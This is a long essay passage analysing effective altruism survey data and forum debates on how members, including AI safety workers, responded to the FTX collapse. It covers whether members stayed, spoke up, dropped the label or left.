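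Satisfaction still shows a fall in a comparison that doesn't rely on memory. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports that people who answered after the FTX collapse gave an average satisfaction rating of 6.95, compared with 7.26 in the 2020 survey. Some of this fall could reflect who answered when, since highly engaged people tend to take the survey early. However, Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction declined over the weeks at every level of engagement, so a change in who was answering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

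### What the most engaged people wanted

Highly engaged respondents had more concerns than others about central organisations and their leaders, but fewer about principles. They were also slightly less likely to want the community to look very different. This may be fairly close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty, since they saw more wrong with the movement than others did but still wanted to keep it recognisable.

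There are less flattering explanations. Highly engaged people know the organisations better, so they could have had specific fixes in mind where people further away wanted a fresh start. Some of them also worked for those organisations and had their own salaries to consider. "Very different" is also vague. Someone on the edge of the movement might have wanted it to focus less on AI, which has little to do with the fraud at FTX.

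Engagement also differs from identification. Respondents place themselves on a scale that runs from having heard of effective altruism to being heavily involved, and the description of the top level mentions working for an organisation aligned with the movement. The scale therefore mixes commitment to the ideas with ties, events and jobs, so it resembles a measure of embeddedness at least as much as one of identification.

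38% of respondents said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities reports no difference between more and less engaged people on this question. Public use of the label may therefore depend on more than a sense of belonging, which should have made more engaged people less likely to distance themselves. Perhaps they did feel more attached, but also had more to lose professionally from the connection.

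Reactions to FTX depended more on which causes people favoured than on how engaged they were in the movement. People who favoured longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-term future from threats such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, were less concerned on every question. They trusted the central organisations more and were less likely to distance themselves from the movement in public. People who favoured work on global poverty and mental health showed the opposite pattern on most of these points.

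This suggests that AI safety staff may have been among the least shaken by FTX, although longtermists are only a rough stand-in for them. The staff may have been more loyal, or they may have thought that a movement that agreed with them about AI was worth supporting despite the scandal. If the second explanation is right, a doubter like Ines should become less forgiving of the community as her belief declines.

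In 2022, Sleegers and Moss found that 84% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, 11% thought the chances were about even, and 5% thought they would probably be gone. Highly engaged people and longtermists were more confident of staying. If retention is 60% after four or five years, between 68% and 74% of people remain after three, so some respondents were probably too optimistic. Similarly, in the workplace studies, ties predicted what employees intended to do much better than what they did.

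### Dropping the name and keeping the work

About a year after FTX collapsed, between December 2023 and early January 2024, 398 people answered a shorter survey about what they had stopped doing. They could report more than one change.

| What respondents had stopped doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Referring to "EA", while still promoting its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Promoting EA, temporarily | 15% |
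| Using online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Promoting EA projects or ideas, permanently | 6.3% |
| Attending EA events | 5.5% |
| Working on any EA projects | 4.3% |
| Donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

Seven times as many people had stopped calling themselves effective altruists as had stopped all work on the movement's projects. The obvious explanation is that the name is easier to give up. Ines would risk her salary, her room and her friendships if she resigned. If she only dropped the name, she would keep her salary and room, and her friends might not notice. Dropping it would also bring her some benefit if strangers now associated it with a convicted fraudster.

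The answers don't support treating dropping the name as a first step towards leaving the movement. People who reported one of the larger changes, such as no longer attending events, tended to report others too. People who had dropped the name were more likely to have paused their promotion of the movement but, if anything, slightly less likely to report the other changes. People dropped the name at every level of satisfaction, whereas most of the larger changes were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the middle of the scale. Moss suggested that many of those who dropped the name fully supported effective altruism but thought this was a bad time to advertise it. Others have given different reasons for avoiding the label, and their arguments went on for years.

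The seven-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference, because almost anyone can stop saying "EA" but only people who work on projects can stop working on them. In the 2024 EA Survey, 29% of respondents said their main way of doing good was working full time on an impactful cause, and another 9% said it was working part time on one. If the shares were similar a year earlier, about 150 of the 398 people could have stopped. The 17 or so who did would be more than one in ten of them. That would still be well below 31%, but the ratio would be closer to three to one.

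The collapse also closed the FTX Foundation, which many people had expected to become one of the movement's largest funders. Some of the 17 may have stopped because their grants disappeared. Others may have finished a project or left for reasons unrelated to FTX. A small survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these cases.

There is more evidence of people pulling back gradually. Compared with a year earlier, 39% said they were at least slightly less engaged and 29% said they were more engaged. Satisfaction had fallen by about another 0.2 points since the end of 2022. Just after the collapse, highly engaged people were clearly more satisfied than moderately engaged ones, but a year later the gap had nearly disappeared, so satisfaction had probably fallen more among the highly engaged. They were also more likely to cite leadership and scandals as reasons for dissatisfaction.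 Loyal members seem to have given the leaders some time and then become impatient, though the survey doesn't show whether they told the leaders so.

### The people missing from the surveys

The researchers recruited the 398 respondents by emailing people who had agreed to hear about further surveys and by posting on effective altruism's main forum. People who had given up on the movement altogether had little reason to respond, and those who had unsubscribed from its emails would probably never have seen the invitation.

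This could produce the pattern in the table even if the work were as easy to leave as the name. Among the 398 respondents, about 123 had dropped the name and 17 had stopped all projects. In a sample of this size, the difference would disappear if another 106 people had stopped their projects and not answered the survey, which would make 123 in each group. Those 106 people would be about 21% of the original 504.

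That is roughly twice the yearly loss implied by the earlier retention estimates. At a loss of 11%, about 49 people would be missing. Adding them to the 17 gives 66 people who had stopped working, compared with 123 who had dropped the name. The ratio falls from seven to one to less than two to one, before any allowance for people who never worked on a project. This correction is probably too large, because some of the 49 would have kept working and only lost interest in surveys. The name still seems easier to leave than the work, but the difference is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

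The bias can also run the other way. A researcher who now tells people she isn't an effective altruist may see no reason to take a survey for effective altruists, even though her work hasn't changed. If many people in AI safety feel like this, 31% is too low, because the survey missed many of those who had dropped the label.

One reader of the results suspected that the unhappiest people had left. Between late 2022 and late 2023, the share of respondents who gave satisfaction scores from 3 to 5 rose, but the share giving 1 or 2 did not. The reader reasoned that if people were generally becoming less satisfied, the lowest scores should have become more common too. Moss thought the idea was neat but that the sample was too small to support it, since very few people had ever given the lowest scores.

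Records of activity are less affected by nonresponse than surveys, because they include people who wouldn't answer a survey. AnonymousEAForumAccount gathered public data on donations, pledges, newsletter subscriptions, web traffic and event attendance in the year after the collapse, and concluded that activity had deteriorated broadly. The surveys had suggested a milder effect, as one would expect if unhappy people had left without answering them. However, donations could also have fallen because donors had less money, and these data don't show whether anyone resigned from a job.

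Mitchell and colleagues avoided this difficulty by following known employees. Someone could do the same for AI safety by listing everyone who worked at its organisations in October 2022 and finding out where each person works now. It would take patience, but the field was still small then, and many of the people in it have public profiles.

### Satisfaction in 2024 and afterwards

The average satisfaction score was 7.26 in the 2020 EA Survey, 7.16 across the whole 2022 survey, and 7.11 in the 2024 survey, a decline that was not statistically significant. In 2024, about 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, slightly more than in 2022.

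Satisfaction in the community may have recovered from its low point of about 6.8 at the end of 2023, but the average can also rise because unhappy people leave. Suppose that 80 members of a group of 100 rate their satisfaction at 7.5 and the other 20 rate it at 4, for an average of 6.8. If half of the unhappy members leave, the average rises to 7.1, although nobody has become happier. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the number of respondents fell by about 42%, from 3,567 in the 2022 survey to 2,078 in the 2024 survey. Some of that fall could be due to less publicity or to boredom with surveys.

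In 2024, respondents who had become involved before 2010 reported an average satisfaction of 6.25, compared with 7.55 for those who joined in 2024. Yet long-standing and newer members did not clearly differ in how likely they thought they were to stay. This bears on loyalty because, if unhappy people tend to leave, the pre-2010 group should be relatively satisfied, since its dissatisfied members have had more than a decade to go.

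This looks much like loyalty as Hirschman described it. It could also be embeddedness, since someone who joined in 2009 may have married another member and built a career in the movement. Or the people who stay that long may never have cared much about enjoying the community, because they were there for the work. Loyalty, by definition, also requires that these people would do better elsewhere, which the survey doesn't show. Few of them can have been working in AI safety the whole time.

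In 2024, people who gave AI risk a higher priority were more satisfied with the community than others, but hardly more likely to expect to stay in it. This weakens the earlier finding that longtermists were more confident of staying. If concern about AI has little to do with whether people expect to stay, those who lose that concern might not leave the community, since they could turn to another of its causes. Ines could do this and remain an effective altruist in good standing, though she would still have to decide whether to leave her job.

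Some reluctance about the name has lasted. When researchers asked in 2024 how comfortable people felt telling others about their involvement with effective altruism, 53% chose an answer above the middle of the scale. Almost half of the people willing to take a survey of effective altruists were therefore, at best, lukewarm about mentioning their involvement. On a separate question about bringing a friend to the movement's spaces, 70% answered above the middle, but the two questions used different scales, so the gap may not mean much.

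The latest figures come from one of the movement's own organisers, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its *Building sustainable momentum* reports that the number of people engaging with the Centre's programmes grew by 20% to 25% in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024. This growth is weak evidence about retention, since newcomers can replace the people who left. A programme with 1,000 participants that lost 200 and gained 400 would grow by 20%.

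### Surveys of AI safety researchers

No published survey of AI safety staff seems to measure how strongly they identify with effective altruism or the rationalist community. The EA Survey has included a question on whether people identify as effective altruists, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't measure how strongly they do. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes a survey of people who work on or follow AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its questions were about research controversies, such as how useful tests remain once AI systems can tell they are being tested.

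The closest available survey is from 2024, when AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. The questions covered personality, moral values, opinions on the field and involvement in the community. Most of the alignment researchers did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AI matches people's general abilities. Such pessimism is therefore common in the field, and people can share it while being certain that the danger is real.

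AE Studio also asked people to guess what the rest of their community thought, and many guessed wrong. Most alignment researchers did not expect human-level AI within five years, but believed that their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be about making significant progress on alignment in time.

Effective altruists also overestimated how much their community favored AI risk and longtermist causes. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how promising a cause is, they gave AI risk an average of 3.84, but predicted that the community would give it 4.43. About a quarter of respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while respondents' predictions implied that more than 40% would agree. AE Studio noted that the predictions matched where the money goes more closely than what people think. Members may be inferring what the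 community believes from what its largest funders pay for.

The survey's design could explain part of this second gap. The effective altruists were predicting the views of the whole community, but AE Studio had sent technical alignment researchers, who presumably care more than most about AI, to a separate questionnaire. Leaving them out would lower the recorded rating without making anyone's prediction wrong. The mistakes that alignment researchers made about one another are harder to attribute to the survey's design, although all 125 were volunteers, most of whom had found the survey on LessWrong or the movement's forum.

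For someone like Ines, errors of this kind could matter more than how attached she feels. If she overestimates how worried her colleagues are, she will also overestimate how alone she is and how badly they would take her doubt. AE Studio did not ask respondents to estimate the probability of extinction, so it is unknown how many alignment researchers would have answered 1%, or how many of their colleagues they would have expected to give that answer.

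## The debate about effective altruist identity, 2022 to 2026

Surveys miss people who have stopped answering them, but some of these people publicly explained why they were leaving the movement. Since 2022, effective altruists have argued on the movement's main forum about whether to stay in it, criticise it or leave. Most of the critics objected to its leaders, culture or spending. Few said that AI was less dangerous than other members believed, and it is hard to find public explanations for leaving from people who reached that view while working in AI safety.

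Many of these posts followed the collapse of FTX. In early November 2022, the exchange's customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't pay them, because billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried also owned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

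Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous example of "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. Members who had recommended effective altruism to their friends now had to explain him to them. Some also blamed the movement's leaders. A commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* cited a Time article which claimed that several leading members had received warnings about FTX or Bankman-Fried, and could not recall ever getting a clear answer about what those leaders had known.

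### Doubts before the collapse

Earlier in 2022, members were already writing about leaving. One much-discussed forum post described how people become disillusioned. At first they are infatuated and rearrange their careers and friendships around the movement. Then they notice that the people they have been deferring to are less reliable than they seemed. Finally they drift away, usually without explaining why. By the time they have worked out what is wrong, they have little hope for the community and don't want to spend more effort on it, so the people with the best criticisms may be the least likely to offer them.

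One reader who had been very involved from about 2012 to 2014 recognised the pattern, and had a collection of half-written explanations that had never seemed worth finishing. Another reader, using Hirschman's terms, said that people become loyal to the idea, find that the reality falls short, and then leave without speaking up because they don't want to harm the project or don't expect anyone to listen.

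Hirschman had expected that people who sacrificed a lot to join a group would complain late but loudly, whereas the people in the post had gone quiet. However, the post described a handful of its author's acquaintances, and some readers doubted that the movement was losing much. One reader thought that disillusioned people's criticisms would be poor on average, because anyone whose talents don't suit the movement's priorities has a motive to reject those priorities. Another had become disillusioned with three demanding groups in a row and concluded that the common factor was their own temperament.

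Also in 2022, a member wrote that people who were miserable in the movement should seriously consider leaving, and gave them her permission. A reader asked what this meant, and said that if it meant nobody would resent them for leaving, it was probably false. The writer then added more specific promises, including that she personally wouldn't dislike anyone for leaving. This is kind, but Ines needs to know how her housemates would react, which a stranger can't tell her.

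Leaving could also be temporary. One commenter left the community for eight months in 2018 to look for a job, even blocking the 80,000 Hours website, and returned soon after signing a contract.

People had also left because of disagreements about principles. In an earlier farewell, *Why I left EA*, Lila objected that the movement's favourite charity recommendations neglected violence and exploitation as causes of poverty. She found the remaining principles, such as giving generously and checking that charities work, too ordinary to keep her in the community.

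### A question or a community

Effective altruists often describe their movement as the question of how to do the most good. On this view, nobody needs to identify with the movement, and Ines's 1% is one more answer to that question. A commenter on Pham's *On Owning Our EA Affiliation* (2024) thought the movement would succeed when it stopped being a movement and its ideas became ordinary values. The commenter argued that a group with a name is easy to attack, and that people who might like a method for comparing charities will resist it if it seems to come from a group that judges them.

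A milder version, presented in *Elements of EA*, treats the identity as five elements that each person can put together for themselves. One reader commented that they wanted to take part in all five, but lived too far from the movement's main cities to form many relationships there and doubted that changing careers was practical. People like this can be effective altruists to whatever degree suits them, and would lose little if they stopped.

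The opposing view is that people sustain difficult work better when they belong to something. In the comments on *The ones that walk away*, a dialogue from January 2023, one reader explained this with an example of two people trading causes. Suppose I care most about malaria but would be better at AI research, while Charlie cares most about AI but would be better at malaria work. If we each work on the other's cause, both causes gain. But I would be foolish to spend ten years on Charlie's cause if he might soon abandon mine, so the trade depends on trust, and a shared identity could supply some of it.

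A doubter could even stay in AI safety honourably on such terms, as long as her colleagues knew she was working on their cause and not hers. If they thought she shared their belief, she would be staying silent about her doubts, even if she had privately accepted those terms.

Effective altruists seem to doubt that their movement is only a question and not an ideology. In a 2022 Twitter poll, 70% of respondents called it an ideology, though anyone could vote.

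### Alice and Bob

In *The ones that walk away*, Alice tells Bob that she has become disillusioned with effective altruism. She still wants to do as much good as she can, still thinks the movement's main causes are important, and would happily work for some of its organisations. But she is less willing to defer to its institutions, and she expects to avoid its events and people. Bob points out that she is still committed to helping others and to thinking carefully about how, and asks why she wants to leave.

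Alice replies that belonging distorts her judgement. When people criticise the movement on Twitter, she gets upset and defends people and arguments that she wouldn't otherwise defend. Knowing about the bias doesn't protect her, because everybody thinks they are above it. Bob objects that this would be a reason never to identify with any group. Alice accepts that, until he asks whether she feels no bond with other people who care about animal suffering. She then argues only that this community, with its group houses, shared offices and conference afterparties, is much more tightly knit than it needs to be.

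If Alice is right about herself, attachment to a group could delay a member from forming doubts in the first place. The students in Van Vugt and Hart's study showed a similar bias when they thought well of a group that had just failed. Unlike them, Alice noticed her bias, which may be why she can leave.

Bob's other argument is that the community makes its members more useful. He has learned a lot from people at its conferences and on its forum, and he suspects Alice would do less good without them. Alice compares this to a church telling its members that leaving would mean breaking their commitment to God, which might be true but is a very convenient thing for a church to believe. When Bob asks whether she has any specific reason to think he is wrong, she says she doesn't and is comfortable with that.

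A reader had expected Alice to argue that staying was no longer the best use of her time. The dialogue's author replied that people need to feel they can leave without violating their moral commitments, even if they can't prove that leaving does the most good. This also matters for critics who stay, because their loyalty gives them leverage only if they might leave. Someone who believes that leaving would always be a moral failure can't threaten to leave.

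Several readers shared Alice's feelings but drew different conclusions. One had decided to stay and push for change, because each disappointed person who left would make the movement less attractive to others like them. Another worried about "evaporative cooling", in which the members with the most doubts leave a group and the views of those who remain become more uniform. A third had once left for a year, not knowing whether they would return, and advised anyone who felt they needed distance to trust that feeling.

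Unlike Ines, who no longer believes in the work but still has breakfast with her colleagues, Alice would keep doing the work and give up the company of the people around her. Alice can also explain her position more easily, because her friends wouldn't lose their jobs if people acted on her beliefs.

### Ten critics without names

In the same month, about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique of the movement. Some of them had been worried since 2017. Each had arrived at most of the criticisms independently before they began talking in the summer of 2022 and found that others agreed. They had written most of the text by the time FTX collapsed, though the scandal may have given them a larger audience.

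Each of these critics could therefore have believed for a while that they were the only one with doubts, as Ines does. Private conversation was enough to correct the mistake. But someone who hinted at the same doubts and got a blank look would not have joined the ten, so the ten's experience can't show how often such conversations succeed.

The ten evidently expected signing to cause them trouble. They may have feared for their jobs and grants, in a movement where a few funders pay for so much, or wanted to avoid weeks of arguing with people they knew. Groups also sometimes withhold names so that readers will discuss the argument instead of the people making it.

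A post can appear anonymous for reasons other than fear. In *Why I'm leaving*, MRo (2024) said goodbye to the movement under a regular username. The forum showed the author as anonymous after MRo deactivated the account. A reader who hadn't seen the original version complained that the missing name made the post less useful, because the writer's identity and history might have been the only new information in it.

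Readers may also trust anonymous critics less. JWS (2024), a frequent poster on the forum, objected when an anonymous account gave someone unexplained career advice about American policy jobs. JWS could not check whether the adviser had ever worked in policy.

This would be especially hard for Ines, because her best evidence is what she has seen in four years of testing. Suppose 1,100 people work in AI safety, 60 of them test models for dangerous abilities, 12 of those 60 work at small non-profits in Berkeley, and two of those 12 have done so for four years. Each detail would make her post more convincing, but together they would let her director narrow the author down to two people. Without the details, she would be an unknown person asserting that the risk is 1%. She also couldn't effectively threaten to resign, since nobody would know who she was.

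In early 2023, the forum started giving less prominence to posts about the community. JWS thinks this also made criticism of the movement less visible, because critical posts often carry the "Community" tag. JWS had not yet checked how often they do. Many users seem to have welcomed the change because scandals had exhausted them. The change probably did little to hide doubts about AI itself, since an essay on the chance of extinction need not be about the community.

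### What the critics objected to

In *I No Longer Feel Comfortable in EA* (2023), the leader of a university group listed several grievances. A book by the philosopher Peter Singer had drawn the student to effective altruism with the idea that careful giving could save many lives. But the student had to answer for a fraudster, the purchase of castles and $2,000 coffee tables, and sexual misconduct in the rationalist community. The student also objected that money that could have gone to poor countries was going to AI researchers. The student still planned to pledge part of their income to charity and to stay friends with other members.

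Many of the replies were about wording. The student had originally described the offenders as polyamorous as well as predatory, and polyamorous readers compared this to saying "predatory gays". The student removed "polyamorous" so that it wouldn't distract from the larger message, but the argument continued. Other readers disputed whether money could be "redirected" from a cause that had no prior claim to it.

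A former employee of Rethink Priorities wrote *You can just leave EA*. The writer had wanted a movement in which everybody could take part in their own way, but thought that from about 2017 effective altruism's central organisations had concentrated on recruiting people into a few careers. According to the writer, the largest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, decided what Rethink Priorities should research and whether it could share the results, and the wish to please that funder made it harder to think clearly. The writer argued for a different kind of movement for a long time before leaving to campaign with PauseAI, and later regretted having lent their name to things they disapproved of.

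The table sorts these critics by what they did and what they mainly objected to.

| Writer or post | What the person did | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Lila | Named voice, then left the community | Principles |
| *The ones that walk away* | Leaves the community but keeps its causes | Community |
| *Doing EA Better* | Anonymous voice | Direction of the movement |
| *I No Longer Feel Comfortable in EA* | Voice, while keeping the friends and the giving | Leaders, community and spending |
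| MRo | Dropped the label and left the forum, but still donates | Priorities and culture |
| *You can just leave EA* | Long voice, then left the community | Leaders and funders |
| JWS | Voice, while identifying less with the movement | Community and arguments about AI risk |

The former Rethink Priorities employee followed Hirschman's sequence most closely, arguing for a long time before leaving. But they left to campaign against a danger they still believed in, which makes them a critic of the movement's strategy rather than someone who had lowered their estimate of the risk.

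### Did the criticism reach beliefs about AI?

AI comes up often in these posts, mostly as a cause that competes with others for money and attention. MRo objected to projects that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous benefits. The university student questioned whether anyone can influence the far future, and asked whether reducing the risk of extinction was a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands your wallet in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. A reader replied that the comparison doesn't apply to people who work on AI risk, because they think the probability is large. To answer the reader, the student would have needed to argue about the probability, as Ines would.

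A few people did dispute the danger itself. One commenter on the student's post thought the movement's concern about AI rested on incorrect beliefs and reasoning. The commenter had considered leaving to promote global health charities directly, but had stayed to write detailed critiques of the arguments. They found the work slow and discouraging, and understood why others didn't bother. In early 2025, a long-standing member listed reasons for no longer feeling committed to the movement, the first being its preoccupation with human-level AI. This member had already argued on the forum that such AI wasn't close.

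At the end of 2024, JWS also had growing doubts about the usual arguments for AI risk and planned to explain them in a series of posts. JWS named Barnett one of the forum's posters of the year for his unorthodox views, and said his posts accounted for much of a major change in JWS's own views on alignment. So members could disagree openly about AI, win praise for it and persuade another member.

However, none of these sceptics mentions a job in AI safety, and Barnett had colleagues who shared his optimism. Only one commenter on the student's post mentioned such a job. That person had never felt comfortable in the movement but stayed connected to it because it was useful for the work, and expressed doubts about the community but none about the danger.

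The collapse of FTX revealed nothing new about AI, so this pattern may simply be reasonable. But it did give members a reason to trust their leaders less, and for people who had taken their estimates from those leaders, that should have mattered. Imagine a member whose own reading of the arguments suggests a 2% chance of catastrophe. She gives her own view a weight of 40% and gives a weight of 60% to leaders who put the chance at 20%:

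0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%.

If the scandal halves the weight she gives the leaders, her estimate falls:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%.

She has good reason to be much less worried, although she has learned nothing about AI. If many members had deferred this heavily, the collapse should have led many to lower their estimates. It might not have done so if members had their own reasons for their views, as perhaps Alice always did. She defers less than before but is still confident that the movement's causes are important. Other members may have thought that poor judgement about a donor was little evidence of poor judgement about a technical subject. A few may have lowered their estimates and kept quiet, as Ines did.

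### The case for using the name

By 2024, Pham thought it had become normal for people to hide their connection to effective altruism, and she argued that members should be open about it. She reasoned that if people hide the connection when their work goes well, the public will hear about the movement only when someone associated with it causes a scandal. She called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each member does better by hiding the connection, although all would be better off if everyone were open.

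Invented numbers can illustrate her argument. In a group of 100 members, each person who is open loses 3 points in missed opportunities and gives each of the other 99 members 0.1 points in better reputation. If everyone is open, each member gains 9.9 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 6.9. But a single member who hides while the rest are open keeps the full 9.9, so each is tempted to hide. If everyone hides, they all get zero.

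Pham had faced some of these problems herself. She worked full time building the movement in Switzerland, where several people had declined to speak at her events or advertise them because of the name, and she had once missed out on a job partly because of it. She also knew of an AI governance organisation that had always been open about its founders' connections to the movement. When OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and commentators linked the attempt to effective altruists, the organisation's outside contacts asked it to explain what had happened. Pham saw this as a sign that they trusted it.

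Some commenters doubted that being open about an effective altruist identity helps other members at all. One, disillusioned with the community but not with all its principles, wondered whether scandals had damaged the name beyond repair. If so, each open member would lower the reputation of the others, and hiding would be best for everyone. This commenter wanted to see data before making a sacrifice that might be useless.

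A development economist raised a different objection, that the label "effective altruist" is usually uninformative. It tells other development economists that the person cares about cost-effectiveness, which is true of this economist, but it suggests to strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area that the person is worried about AI, which is not. The economist doesn't hide the connection to effective altruism.

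If many people reason this way, the name will come to mean what the economist fears. Members who doubt the danger will avoid a label that implies belief in it, those who keep the label will be more worried on average, and the next doubter will have a stronger reason to avoid it. A newcomer looking for other sceptics among self-described effective altruists would then find few, even if there were plenty nearby. Another commenter suggested terms for branches of the movement, like those that let someone support a political party but not its most radical wing, though effective altruism doesn't seem to have developed such terms yet.

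### Is it honest to keep one's distance?

The dispute became heated in March 2025, when *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) accused the company's staff of misleading the public. The post cited Daniela Amodei's remark that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism". It also quoted Amanda Askell, an early employee, as saying that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization". The critics complained that a reader who knew only these remarks would picture an ordinary technology company with a few effective altruists on staff, when in fact many employees had joined for reasons closely tied to the movement.

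Defenders replied that the two women's quotations totaled 44 words in an article that had already mentioned the company's links to the movement. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* noted that Askell's website displays her membership of Giving What We Can, which would be strange if she were trying to hide her past. Another thought that Anthropic's staff had a better reason than the FTX scandal to distance themselves from the movement, because Anthropic has decided to try to build human-level AI while much of the movement still debates whether anyone can safely try.

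Whether distancing is honest depends on what the listener ends up believing. The economist avoids the label in the Bay Area because it would give people a false impression. Someone who asks an Anthropic executive about effective altruism probably wants to know whether the movement's people and ideas shaped the company. An answer that makes the connection seem trivial would mislead them, even if every word is true. One sentence about past involvement and present disagreements would prevent this.

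People may not know their own motives for distancing themselves from effective altruism. One commenter listed several, including a wish to seem likeable, and suspected that what felt like a strategic choice was often a reaction to the movement's low status. Another thought that members avoid the label to look impartial, just as people trust a baseball fan's prediction more if he doesn't mention which team he supports.

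Nearly all of this argument concerns people who believe in the cause and avoid the name, but a doubter can mislead people by keeping the name. If Ines introduces herself in Berkeley as an effective altruist who tests AI models, her listeners will assume that she is worried about extinction. She can remain a silent stayer without telling a lie. By the same test, her position is harder to defend than that of the economist, who stopped using the word where it would mislead.

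### Departures since 2024

In the comments on MRo's farewell, a community organiser said they often heard similar complaints and asked whether members would "silently abide" while the movement changed, or have to leave. The organiser thought many were already leaving. LotteG (2024), in *There and back again*, described discovering the movement as a first-year student in 2016, leaving it, and later returning. Some departures may not have been entirely voluntary. Hutchinson (2024), in *Friendship as a sacred value*, recalled that after the FTX crash, people thinking about how to make the community happy and safe sometimes wanted particular members to leave or behave differently.

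*You can just leave EA* gives the boldest advice on friendship, telling readers that they can keep their friends without the label and that friends who would object aren't good ones. This works well for someone like the invented Tomas, who lives with nurses and teachers. It is less useful to Ines, who could lose her room if her friends objected.

Many people in AI safety now seem to identify only weakly with effective altruism, or not at all. JWS wrote at the end of 2024 that many people were "explicitly or implicitly abandoning the movement", and felt less attached to it than they had for a long time. JWS also expected the forum's figures to show falling activity overall but a growing share of posts about AI safety. The organiser who replied to MRo complained of an influx of people interested in AI who had no background in effective altruism or charitable giving. People in AI safety may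 therefore use the movement's forum for professional purposes without feeling that they belong to the movement.

People can reject effective altruism and still think AI is dangerous. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong and closed its shared Berkeley offices in 2023, takes the danger very seriously. JWS understood Lightcone's position to be that effective altruism "should be disavowed and dismantled", but also noted that almost no organisation is closer to the movement. JWS lived half a world away and didn't know the people involved, so this is an outsider's reading of a public quarrel.

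More recently, some members have come to see effective altruism as a legacy movement that AI safety will outgrow, while others want it to take on a wider range of problems that advanced AI could cause. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety staff still use the label in 2026. If newcomers increasingly arrive without it, loyalty to effective altruism can't be what keeps them in their jobs, though they may still live with colleagues, which could make leaving harder.

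## Accounts from people in AI safety

Many people in AI safety have written about their doubts, but hardly any describe Ines's position. Most still thought AI was very dangerous but had lost faith in the field's strategy, their employer or the people around them. Some kept quiet for months or years before speaking up, and gave as reasons fear, affection for colleagues, secrecy rules and trouble putting the doubt into words. These reasons are hard to separate because their colleagues were often also their friends.

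### An office in Berkeley

According to Transformer, it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, coworkers and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. In effective altruist and rationalist circles, some researchers live with, date and talk online with only one another. This is a journalist's generalisation, not a count. The article's sources mostly thought people handled the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith, and academics often date each other too.

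From August 2021 to March 2023, Lightcone rented offices in Berkeley for people working on AI and other threats to humanity's survival. Between 500 and 600 people used them, counting guests and people who came only to parties, and three organisations had their main office there. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

Sharing a building didn't necessarily bring people close. One of the organisers complained that the people there had invested little in each other. Few new collaborations began there except between people with a long history, and he thought this was partly because they socialised elsewhere. A study that measured friendship by shared offices would overestimate many people's ties.

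### Why Lightcone closed it

In January 2023, Lightcone told users of its offices that they would close in March. Its head, Oliver Habryka, had spent almost a decade building things for the effective altruist and rationalist communities. He said the offices made sense only if effective altruism and AI safety were roughly on track, and he no longer trusted that they were. He thought there was a serious chance that helping them grow was making the world worse.

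Habryka's reasons concerned AI as well as FTX. Safety researchers had worked on training models with people's ratings of the models' answers, and he guessed that this had helped commercialize AI and attract a lot of investment. He also thought that people from these communities, or their ideas, had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If he was right, giving office space to people who feared AI could bring the danger closer.

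Habryka had doubts about strategy but still worried about AI. He stayed in the field, and Lightcone kept running LessWrong. Hirschman described the boycott, in which customers stop buying but intend to return if the firm changes, as a response halfway between exit and voice. Closing the offices was something like a boycott, since Habryka withdrew a service, invited everyone affected to argue with him about it, and thought he would probably return to this kind of work eventually.

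Most people with doubts have much less leverage than Habryka. Three organisations had to start renting their rooms themselves or make other plans, whether or not they agreed with him, while Ines can withdraw only her own labour.

Habryka worried, as a junior employee might, about being left out of an inner circle, even though he had founded the offices. He also gave in to social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. Many researchers had told him they thought better after getting away from Berkeley or the core of the community, though he didn't know whether their work showed it.

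Several readers thanked Habryka for his openness. Another told him that many people had found his comments on the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, shockingly unprofessional. Habryka replied that people already had strong incentives to keep such opinions to themselves. He said that others shared his opinions, but that he seemed to be the only one who had told the wider community. He later spoke to MacAskill and changed his mind on a few points, but stood by most of what he had written. Speaking up had helped him correct some of his own mistakes, and it might do the same for Ines.

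### Four years before speaking publicly

Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in 2015 for less pay than Google had offered her. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she says she enjoyed the research, at least for a time, and met many of her friends through LessWrong and MIRI. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, whose staff and events overlapped with MIRI's.

Taylor recalls that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away, a range that ends in 2032. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner, and the institute became much more secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another about their work, in case someone had to reveal that they had a secret project. Taylor disagreed with both the timelines and the secrecy.

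Taylor claims that people tried hard to change her mind and told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. They discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because a real discussion among rationalists might make it arrive sooner. Someone in the community said that if she disagreed about the timing, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would reject that argument.

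The people who argued with her evidently knew that she disagreed, so she didn't stay silently. But after leaving MIRI in 2017, she published little about her experience there until October 2021, largely, she says, because she was afraid.

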